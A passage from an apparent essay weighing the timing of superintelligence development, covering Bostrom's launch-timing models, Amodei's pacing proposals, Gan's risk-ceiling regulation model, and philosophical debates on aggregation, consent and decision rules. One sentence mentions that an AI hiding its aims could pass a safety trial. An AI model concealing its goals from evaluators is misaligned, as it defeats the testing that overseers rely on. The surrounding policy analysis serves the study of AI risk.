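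The doubt about people's preferences is a guess, but Bostrom's example supports it. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. To account for this, he uses a utility curve on which extra years lose value, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics research. Someone with that curve would refuse the coin flip but, without discounting, would still accept a 93 percent risk of death for a life expectancy of 1,400 years instead of 40. A curve that fits ordinary medical choices may be a poor guide to what people would accept in a gamble this extreme.

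### Killing 97 percent of humanity

Another objection came from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which says that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, the simple condition would equally favour killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but for anyone who cares even a little about future generations, it is better than a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

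Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model to show only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He also thought there might be reasons to treat a lottery that kills part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. A lottery with survivors leaves people with very unequal lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equality of outcomes as well as equality of chances.

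The first answer is right about the model, but it also means that higher life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch. The second is less convincing at such high risks, because a developer who expects a machine to kill everyone and switches it on anyway is doing much more than allowing progress to continue. The objection also applies to the later models, in which the best launch date can still carry a risk of 20 or 30 percent.

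### Doubts about 1,400 years

Superintelligence might extend life far less than Bostrom assumes. Ageing may be harder to reverse than to understand, and new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. Bostrom himself expects those steps to slow medical advances from AI that falls just short of superintelligence.

For someone who doesn't discount the future, moderate doubt changes surprisingly little. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that a successful AI delivers 1,400-year lives, and that otherwise people still have 40 years left. Their life expectancy after a safe launch is then

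0.1 × 1400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years,

which gives a break-even risk of 77 percent. A small chance of an enormous gain accounts for most of the total. With a 3 percent discount rate, the same doubt lowers the break-even risk to 7 percent. Bostrom's high figures can therefore survive either scepticism about longer lives or a preference for the near future, but a person who has both should accept far less risk. Better quality of life would raise the figure again.

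### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom examined what is lost through delay, more than twenty years before he wrote about the best time to launch superintelligence. He took an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. He observed that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and that each year of delay means some of those lives never happen. He still concluded that people who want the greatest total well-being should try to maximise safety rather than speed.

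If civilisation could last for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of its future, and ordinary deaths would hardly affect the total. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years.

Some people also use the same vast future as a reason to speed up, because delay helps only if it makes that future more likely. If safety research needs advanced models to study, a pause that comes too early may achieve little. While humanity waits, it also faces other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might reduce. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a model by Damon Binder that weighs these continuing dangers against the one-time risk of launching AI.

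Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and a successful launch would end all other extinction risks. If those other risks total 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest if it waits 29 years, until the AI risk is below 1 percent. If they total 1 percent a year, the best wait is about eight years. Bostrom's person-affecting model gives a best wait of eight months for the same AI risk. The choice of whose lives count can therefore matter more than any other input, but even the impersonal view doesn't support waiting forever.

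The impersonal argument also assigns no value to a future without humans. If the machines that replaced humanity had lives worth living, extinction would be a smaller loss than the calculation implies. That is hard to judge, since nobody knows whether such machines would feel anything.

### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei shares many of Bostrom's hopes for medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work to prevent disasters can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his central claim, that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', companies in democratic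 countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments to seek a wider international agreement.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing development without stopping it. In 2023, many researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei didn't sign it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports his explanation that the models at the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people to any significant degree.

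The number of ordinary deaths gives a rough test of his proposal. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI would otherwise have prevented all of these deaths, a one-year delay loses about 62 million lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million existing people in expectation. By this count, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a point. For someone who accepts the 10 percent median in the latest AI Impacts survey, a fall to 9 percent would be enough. The threshold is lower if AI would take years to prevent most deaths.

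In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. Bostrom's models allow for this, since the risk falls as safety work advances, but they don't explain what makes it fall.

A slowdown of a year or two may not be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that this would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful operations and moderate caution are enough, and calls even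 Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Lifland wants to make the risk very small and therefore favours a long wait when safety progress is slow. In Bostrom's model, slow progress is often a reason to launch immediately, because the wait should end as soon as another year of delay would take more life from existing people than it would save.

### Waiting to learn

A delay can also give people time to learn how dangerous a technology is, even if it doesn't make the technology any safer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the adoption of a technology while society is still learning about its harms.

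Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits of 3 a year for 20 years, or 60 in total, but there is a 30 percent chance that using it everywhere would also cause irreversible damage of 100. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 30. Now suppose a two-year trial in a few places would reveal, at negligible cost, whether the system is harmful. People could then reject it if it is harmful, or adopt it for the remaining 18 years and gain 54 if it is safe. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 54 = 37.8. The extra 7.8 comes from learning whether the system is harmful, since the trial doesn't change the system.

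The result depends on the damage being irreversible. If people could easily undo it, they might as well adopt the system now and abandon it if something went wrong. The result also depends on the trial revealing the danger. Some harms appear only when everybody uses a system, and an AI that hides its aims, like the one in *AI 2027*, might pass the trial.

Bostrom similarly adds tests to his own model. The developers consider it equally likely that their system's initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the average risk before any test is 50 percent. A system with a risk of 80 percent fails a test 80 percent of the time. Leaving aside any improvement from safety work, a single pass would lower the average risk to about 20 percent. The best plan is then to launch earlier after several passes and later after failures, which is useful only if developers are willing to wait when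 the results are bad.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Pacing proposals are often presented as a way to limit the danger without losing the lead to a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether a regulator can do both. Gan starts from proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. They include a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a ban on using a company's newest models for AI research, and a limit on the catastrophic risk from each company, for example 1 percent per month.

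His model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. A company divides its computing power between customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A catastrophe, which here means losing control of AI irreversibly, arrives with the hazard

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

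F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast that capability rises. The first term, h, is the danger of operating a model of that capability, and it lasts as long as people use the model. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

The regulator caps risk at 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. It also allows no advance in capability to come more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan chose 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

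Without safety knowledge, the last model in the sequence would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it under the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times. This takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, even if all computing power goes to safety. The regulator has 30 months, so it can keep both promises unless safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

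That calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI, so Gan also looks for a policy that would work in practice. The company first spends a year only on safety. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Under this policy, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

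| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises (1 = assumed) | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| One year of safety work, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69; 2% at 1 | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then a smaller share to safety | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% |
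| One year of safety work, then the usual share to safety | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 4.7% |

Under the strictest of these policies, customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, so their loss is 100 percent over the first two years, although it is 13 percent over five. Better evidence that safety research works would reduce the loss, because the regulator could then choose a less strict policy.

The monthly ceiling protects much less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under Gan's policies is far lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

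### Where the 75 percent comes from

Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, which judged that this would be the risk at full speed. The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same example, in which outside safety checks lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats these checks as a one-year pause and calculates how productive the research must be to lower the risk that much. His 8 percent therefore follows from the group's judgments and his own model, and is not independent evidence for either.

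He points out that other estimates are much lower, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, and the ceiling came down in proportion, the policy that leaves an 8 percent risk in his main case would leave about 0.6 percent. Customers would still give up 13 percent of services, but the risk would fall by about 9 percentage points instead of 67.

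Slowing down can also increase the risk. In Gan's scenario, requiring fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk by 5.4 points if safety research produced no useful knowledge, because the company would spend longer operating dangerous models.

The scenario also gives only limited support to Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. Under Gan's main assumptions, a one-year pause works best at the start, when the current model is still fairly safe, and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting until month 9 is better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. Even then, the difference is small, with a risk of 27 percent for the later pause and 30 percent for the early one.

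Gan assumes that companies follow the rules and that assessors can measure a monthly chance of catastrophe. Nobody can yet measure that chance reliably. Gan's analysis, like Jones's spending rule, also lacks a measurement of the effect of safety research.

He reports the risk and the lost services separately and doesn't convert one into the other. This avoids putting a price on human lives, but it leaves the regulator to decide whether 13 percent of services is worth giving up. Lost services are also not the only harm from delay. If AI would have prevented all ordinary deaths, about 0.76 percent of the people alive today would die because of the extra year. That is a terrible loss, but it is much smaller than the expected loss of life prevented by a 9-point fall in extinction risk, let alone a 67-point fall.

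## Whether many small benefits can outweigh a great loss

Gan's regulator has to weigh lost services, spread thinly over many customers, against a risk of mass death. Weighing AI's everyday benefits against its dangers poses a similar problem. If AI saved each of 100 million workers ten minutes a day, the time would be worth more than 80 billion dollars a year at 20 dollars an hour. That equals about 8,000 lives valued at 10 million dollars each. But each worker would gain only ten minutes a day, far less than any of the 8,000 people would lose by dying.

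Philosophers call this kind of adding across people aggregation. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, distinguishes three positions on it:

- **Full aggregation:** enough small benefits can outweigh any loss.
- **No aggregation:** numbers never count, so preventing one grave harm comes before preventing any number of lesser ones.
- **Partial aggregation:** only benefits comparable in size to the loss count against it. Enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but headaches never can.

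According to Kelleher's *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* (2014), most consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, accept full aggregation, and most of their opponents reject it.

### The man in the transmitter room

The best-known case against full aggregation comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Heavy equipment has fallen on the arm of a technician at a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station should free him immediately, however many people are watching.

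Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses a similar case in which a bystander can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man, but doing so will make all the passengers late. She thinks the bystander must stop it, however many passengers there are. One reason is that nobody suffers the sum of the delays. Even if there are a million passengers, each loses only a few minutes, and none has a complaint as strong as the man's. Another is that citing the delays as a reason to let him die would disrespect him.

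Marina Moreno's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher John Taurek. Five people each need a fifth of a supply of medicine to survive, and another person, David, needs all of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek asked for whom that would be better. It is better for each of the five and worse for David, but Taurek could find nobody for whom five survivors are better than one.

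Few people can accept this. Francis points out that someone who refuses to aggregate can't say that preventing a broken leg for each of a million people matters more than preventing two broken legs for one person. Partial aggregation avoids both extremes. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, a person's claim to be helped counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. People should then satisfy the greatest total of the claims that count.

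On this view, saving office workers ten minutes a day would never count against a death, but curing cancer or preventing paralysis would. This objection could therefore defeat much of the case for AI based on office work, but not the medical case.

### From headaches to deaths

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that people who reject full aggregation already accept the premises needed to prove it. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilations, enough of which are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from each step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

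One way to resist the argument is to deny one of its steps, most plausibly the last one before death. But then a single death would have to be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks seriously about it believes that. The other way is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Norcross imagines a driver who must steer a runaway trolley towards one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than one death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

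Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches a similar conclusion by way of everyday risks. The argument has two premises:

1. One death is better than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people.
2. That risk is better than a 24-hour headache for each of the five million.

By transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches.

The first premise looks safe if the risks are independent, because five people would die on average and there is a 96 percent chance that more than one would. It is less obvious if a single accident would kill either all five million or nobody, because almost certainly no one would die, even though the average is still five. The second premise is hard to deny. According to a figure that Francis quotes, a one-in-a-million chance of death is roughly the risk of ten car journeys in the United States. If a life is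 valued at 10 million dollars, that risk is valued at 10 dollars, which many people would pay to avoid a day's headache.

The first premise compares deaths with risks of death, and in the second each person accepts a risk of death to avoid a headache of their own. Only the conclusion weighs headaches against someone else's death. A defender of partial aggregation can therefore accept both premises and reject the conclusion, on the grounds that people may run risks for their own comfort but may not let somebody else die for it. But the defender then has cyclical preferences, preferring one death to the risks, the risks to the headaches, and the headaches to the death. Francis, who assumes partial aggregation, admits that it produces such cycles even where no risk is involved.

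Another reply requires giving up less. Curran grants for the sake of argument that letting the man on the track die might be the better outcome, but still holds that it would be wrong. Norcross's argument is about which outcome is better, so by itself it can't refute her view. It is still a challenge for anyone who thinks people should always bring about the better outcome.

### When the same people gain and bear the risk

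Norcross also points out that raising a speed limit can be right, even though it causes a few deaths for the convenience of many people. But most of the people whom a higher limit endangers also save time on the road, so this case is quite different from the transmitter room.

A vaccine example discussed by Francis shows the difference. The vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would give each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. About 100 children would die, but if the disease is bad enough, every child has better prospects with the vaccine than without it, so a doctor could justify it to each parent without mentioning any other child.

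In Jones's models of growth and extinction, everyone shares both the growth and the danger, so each person could accept for themselves a risk of just under half a percent in exchange for a lasting 3 percent gain. Objections to adding up small benefits across different people therefore don't apply, though a critic can still dispute the value placed on life or the estimate of the risk.

It becomes one when the gains and risks fall on different people. Suppose an AI system raises income by 3 percent for nine people in ten and does nothing for the tenth, and everyone bears a 0.1 percent risk of death. The tenth person gets only the risk. The only way to justify the system to her is to point to what other people gain, which is exactly what critics of aggregation reject. (A launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity for the benefit of the rest would be the extreme case.)

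Compensation could keep the tenth person from losing out. With Jones's figures, a 0.1 percent risk is worth about 0.6 percent of income, so if incomes were equal, the nine winners could cover her loss by each giving up less than 0.1 percent of their income. But this works only if they actually pay her.

Even when everyone faces the same risk, taking it can be more worthwhile for some people than for others. In Bostrom's model, for example, the best launch date for old people differs from the best date for young people.

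### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

The vaccine looks good when judged by each child's prospects beforehand (what philosophers call *ex ante*), but worse when judged by outcomes afterwards (*ex post*). About 100 families will have lost a child, and each of the other children will have avoided only a disease that wasn't going to kill them.

Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) describes a case in which the two approaches assign different claims to the same people. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five available doses of a medicine. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease unless each gets a dose as a vaccine. If claims are judged by prospects, Bernard's is by far the strongest, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. If they are judged by outcomes, the claims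 on the two sides are equal, because one person dies either way.

The same split can arise over AI. Suppose an AI system would save each of a health service's 100 million patients an hour a year, worth 20 dollars, but give each an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error. Each patient would accept that risk for 10 dollars, so the system improves everyone's prospects. After a year, though, about 100 patients will have died from errors, and nobody else will have gained more than an hour. Someone who judges by outcomes and does not think saved hours can outweigh deaths would reject the system.

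If the danger is instead a one-in-a-million chance of a single failure that kills all 100 million, each patient's prospects and the average number of deaths stay the same, but almost certainly nobody will die. A person who judges by outcomes, and discounts each possible death by how unlikely it is, could reject the first system and accept the second. That is odd, because most people consider a catastrophe worse than the same number of scattered deaths.

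Francis has a different objection to judging by outcomes. Suppose Bill faces a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of death, and removing it would mean letting 99 million people suffer broken fingers. His risk is clearly too small to justify that. If 99 million people each face the same risk from one lottery, someone will probably die, so a person who judges by outcomes would now stop the lottery and let the fingers break. But neither Bill's risk nor anyone else's has changed. Treating somebody's claim as stronger because other people are also at risk is a form of the aggregation that this approach was meant to avoid.

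### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Curran's main target is longtermism, the view that helping people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority. Her central case concerns AI. A philanthropist, Arthur, can pay for an operation for ten patients, who will almost certainly survive with it and certainly die without it. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all. His donation would halve that risk, so in expectation it would save

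100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives.

Full aggregation favours the research, by fifty lives to ten. Curran argues that anyone who would stop the train has to favour the patients.

In terms of prospects, each patient can avoid certain death, while each of the 100 million can have their risk of death reduced by one in two million. If numbers never count, we should help the patients. Partial aggregation favors the others only if so small a reduction in risk counts against a certain death. To test this, Curran asks whether a person could refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare someone else the larger one. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility, and crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will hit him. Most people think he has to cross, so his tiny risk doesn't count against the child's likely death. By the same test, the claims of the 100 million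 don't count against those of the ten patients.

Curran concludes that each citizen's claim also shrinks to almost nothing when we judge by outcomes. If the citizens' risks were independent of one another, Arthur could expect about 100 deaths without his donation and 50 with it, and he could tell the patients that he was saving 50 people instead of 10. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. His donation has a 99.99995 percent chance of making no difference, so he can't honestly say that he expects anyone to die for lack of it.

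One might object that the harm at stake is death in both cases, so Arthur should first treat the 100 million claims as comparable to the patients' and then discount them for improbability. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that saves many travellers time but gives the only inhabitant of an island a tiny risk of death from a falling plane. If the islander's claim counted as a claim against death before any discounting, no amount of convenience could justify the route.

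Refusing to aggregate therefore weakens both sides of the argument about AI. Someone who says that ten minutes a day for millions of people can't outweigh a few deaths has to explain why a one-in-two-million chance for each of them can. Curran notes that the same problem affects preparation for natural disasters. She doesn't think this proves the sceptics right, because it may equally be evidence that their view is wrong. She thinks a good moral theory should let people both save the man on the track and work against catastrophes, but there may be no theory that consistently allows both. Moreno similarly argues that someone who rejects all aggregation should probably focus on the near and medium term rather than the far future.

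How much this matters in practice depends on how much the risk falls. A policy that cut everyone's risk from 10 to 9 percent would give each person one chance in a hundred of being saved. If Harry had a 1 percent chance of dying on the road, many people would excuse him from crossing, so on Curran's own test that reduction might well count. Her argument is much stronger against a single donation that lowers the risk by one in two million. But 20,000 such donations would together lower it by a percentage point, so a rule that dismisses each one could exclude a set of donations that looks worthwhile as a whole.

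### Small risks of serious harm

Francis tries to keep partial aggregation without ignoring small risks. He compares 100 Texans who face certain death with eight million New Yorkers who face a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all of them will die. Protecting the New Yorkers prevents 800 deaths in expectation but, as in Arthur's case, will almost certainly save nobody.

His argument begins with an easier choice. A lottery will kill 800 New Yorkers at random, and the only way to stop it is to let one Californian, Ted, die. Surely 800 lives matter more than one. Yet each New Yorker's risk beforehand is only one in ten thousand, so a small risk of death must be able to count against a certain death. Francis adds that the strength of a person's claim can't depend on how many others share it, so each New Yorker's claim still counts when the danger changes from 800 certain deaths to a small chance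 that everyone dies. The New Yorkers should therefore be saved, and by the same reasoning Arthur should fund the research.

If a small risk of death counts as a grave matter, it might seem to rule out every trivial benefit, so that nobody could drive to a pharmacy for aspirin because driving endangers pedestrians. Francis avoids this conclusion by distinguishing three effects a claim can have.

| Claim against | Weight in the total | Can count against a certain death | Can stop trivial claims from counting |
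|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | Large | Yes | Yes |
| A small risk of death | Small | Yes | No |
| A headache | Small | No | No |

Small benefits can therefore outweigh small risks of death, even when someone will almost certainly die. Francis illustrates this with in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and the screens on aeroplanes make up 0.003 to 0.01 percent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to spending, making the screens kills 100 to 330 people a year. Few people think airlines must remove them. But if a chemical used to make the screens were certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, many more people would want to ban it.

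Joe Horton, another philosopher, finds it bizarre to give a life absolute priority over headaches when the victim is known but not when chance will determine who dies. Francis replies that a known victim has a complaint that no one has when many people each face a small risk. That difference is real, but it makes the justification depend heavily on what people happen to know, so a company could make its product easier to justify by not finding out whom it will kill.

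For AI, his view brings back both arguments that Curran's case had weakened. Tiny reductions in extinction risk count, and so do small everyday benefits, as long as the risk to each person is small. He doesn't say how large a risk must be before trivial claims stop counting. Estimates run from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the AI researchers' 10 percent, so a great deal could depend on that threshold.

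### Consent

A gamble may improve everyone's prospects even though nobody has agreed to it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. By contrast, Häggström observes, Sam Altman was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

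The example combines two objections, that the jump is too risky and that the driver didn't ask permission. For a passenger with forty years left, a 1 percent risk of death shortens life by almost five months on average, so the jump would be a terrible choice even if the passenger agreed to it. If the driver instead took a slightly faster road that added a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal crash, few passengers would expect him to ask. Consent seems to matter more as the risk grows.

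Häggström recognises that patients' right to refuse a treatment doesn't transfer easily to large projects. If everyone affected had a veto, one person could stop any power station or railway, and the technological progress that has made people richer would end. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that without a veto, it is misleading to speak of informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

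Governments routinely impose risks on people without their individual consent when they set speed limits, permit factories and route aircraft over homes. A veto over AI would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, such as patients who would have to wait longer for a cure. The lack of unanimous agreement therefore can't be enough to condemn AI development.

But the comparison with ordinary policy has limits. Most everyday risks are far smaller than the estimates for AI, and an accident leaves survivors who can sue, vote or change the rules. A legislature that raises a speed limit also has to answer to the drivers. Häggström similarly wants collective consent for AI, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He says none of this exists at present.

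Voters would have to settle on one level of risk for everybody. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put the highest chance of extinction he would accept for the sake of AI at 2 percent, and calls this figure a person's "Faust parameter". Someone else might accept only 0.01 percent, but extinction can't be rationed by preference. Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a fresh 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be

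0.98³⁵ ≈ 49 percent.

A limit that voters had approved would have to cover the whole course of AI development, including releases by companies in other countries. National elections are poorly suited to setting such a limit because an American vote, for example, would leave out about 96 percent of the people at risk.

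## How to choose when the probability of catastrophe is disputed

Voters or legislators who had to set a limit on AI risk would have to do so before experts agreed on how large the risk is. They couldn't calculate expected utility without choosing a probability of catastrophe. Some other decision rules need no probabilities, and others give bad outcomes extra weight. People who agree about every possible outcome can therefore still disagree about what to do if they use different rules.

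### Three rules, three choices

This example uses invented figures. A society can develop AI at full speed, develop it slowly enough to leave time for safety work, or halt. It doesn't know which of three worlds it is in. In the benign world, powerful AI turns out well. In the ordinary world, AI brings a gain of 2 or 3 percent. In the dangerous world, AI built at full speed kills everyone. Life today is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0.

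| | Benign world (30%) | Ordinary world (65%) | Dangerous world (5%) | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 200 | 103 | 0 | 126.95 | 0 | 100 |
| Paced course | 180 | 102 | 80 | 124.3 | 80 | 20 |
| Halt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Regret is how much less an option yields than the best option on the list would have yielded in the same world. Halting in the benign world has a regret of 100, because it yields 100 and full speed would have yielded 200.

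Anyone who maximises expected value would choose full speed. Someone who follows **maximin**, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would halt. Someone who follows **minimax regret**, keeping the largest possible regret as small as possible, would choose the paced course.

The expected values are close, so a modest change in the odds is enough to reverse their order. Suppose the benign world keeps its 30 percent and the dangerous world has a probability of p. Full speed is then worth 132.1 − 103p and the paced course 125.4 − 22p, so pacing is better once p exceeds

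6.7 / 81 ≈ 8.3 percent.

Someone who thinks the danger is 5 percent should go ahead at full speed, while someone who thinks it is 10 percent should slow down. Halting never has the highest expected value here. Even if all of the remaining 70 percent belonged to the dangerous world, the paced course would be worth 110.

These comparisons depend on the assumption that pacing brings 80 in the dangerous world, which is at least as contestable as the 5 percent. Safety researchers might achieve little with the extra time, or a less careful rival might catch up. If pacing brought only 40 in the dangerous world, it would be better than full speed only when the chance of danger was above 16 percent. If it brought only 20, it would never be the best choice, because full speed would be better up to about a 31 percent chance of danger and a halt would be better above that. Two people who agree on the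 chance of danger can therefore disagree about pacing because they disagree about whether it works.

### What maximin and regret leave out

Maximin ignores both the possible gains and the odds of the worst outcome, so it would favour a halt even if full speed had a payoff of a million in the benign world and the dangerous world had a probability of one in a billion. Few people live this way, since anyone who did would never cross a road to collect a prize. The rule is more plausible when nobody has any idea of the odds and the worst outcome is intolerable. Extinction may well be intolerable, but people do have some idea of the odds, however poor.

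Maximin also requires a safe option, and halting AI is safe in the table only by assumption. A society that halted AI could still die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If that possibility is counted, the worst outcome of every option is 0, and maximin can't rank them.

A rule that ignores probabilities can also give great influence to views that hardly anyone holds. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) considers someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Under maximin, a theory that this person thinks is almost certainly false can determine the choice if it rates some option as terrible enough. Choosing by the median rating avoids this problem but ignores extremes. In the three worlds, it would favour full speed by 103 to 102 and give no weight to extinction.

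Minimax regret does count gains, since missing one is a regret. The standard objection is that the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would bring 300 in the benign world and 0 in the other two. It would be a poor choice, with an expected value of 90 and a largest regret of 103. But because 300 is now available in the benign world, the paced course's largest regret rises to 120, while full speed's is still 100. Minimax regret now favours full speed, so a lobbyist could change the recommended policy by suggesting a plan that nobody would adopt.

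The result also depends on how finely people divide the possible worlds. The 80 might be an average, with an 80 percent chance that pacing preserves today's 100 and a 20 percent chance that everyone dies anyway. Splitting the dangerous world into those two cases leaves the expected values unchanged. But the paced course has a regret of 100 in the case where pacing fails, so all three options tie at 100 and the rule gives no guidance.

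### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value avoids both problems, but a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can dominate it. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that full speed leads to a future worth a billion, that chance adds 1,000 to the expected value of full speed. This is far more than anything else in the table, and the 5 percent chance of extinction then hardly matters. An opponent could reply with a one-in-a-million chance that full speed leads to a future as bad as that one is good, which would cancel the gain.

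Philosophers call it fanaticism to hold that any good outcome is worse than a tiny chance of something sufficiently better, and that any bad outcome is better than a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster (Russell 2021, *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*). Under expected value, a chance ε of gaining V beats a certain gain of v whenever V is larger than v/ε, so even the smallest chance can outweigh a certain gain if the possible prize has no upper limit.

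Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with 2,000 dollars who could either buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria or pay for research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the bednets would save a billion people. Wilkinson also finds this intuitively wrong, but he still defends fanaticism because people's intuitions about small probabilities are notoriously poor and because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

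Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard the alternatives are. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by a further 0.1 percent. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

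Suppose someone is offered a series of trades, each of which increases a prize in exchange for a tiny extra risk of losing it. There are three kinds of theory about what to do. On a reckless theory, the person should accept every trade. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize is worth a tiny extra risk. On the third kind, a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement, which some defenders of partial aggregation have to accept.

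Beckstead and Thomas describe a case that is awkward for timidity, even though timidity sounds sensible. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of people, however large, is no better than a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000. But the 10 percent plan can be changed in steps, each of which saves ten times as many people in 99 out of every 100 successful cases and one person fewer in the remaining case. Each step looks like a clear improvement, yet after 1,000 steps the plan saves nobody in that remaining case and has become the 9.9 percent gamble, which the theory says is no better than the original plan.

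The usual way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, as Jones's model does with a γ of 2. Beckstead and Thomas object that how much good an action does today would then depend on what has happened in remote galaxies. If enough good things happened there long ago, total value might already be close to the ceiling, and ending poverty on Earth would add almost nothing.

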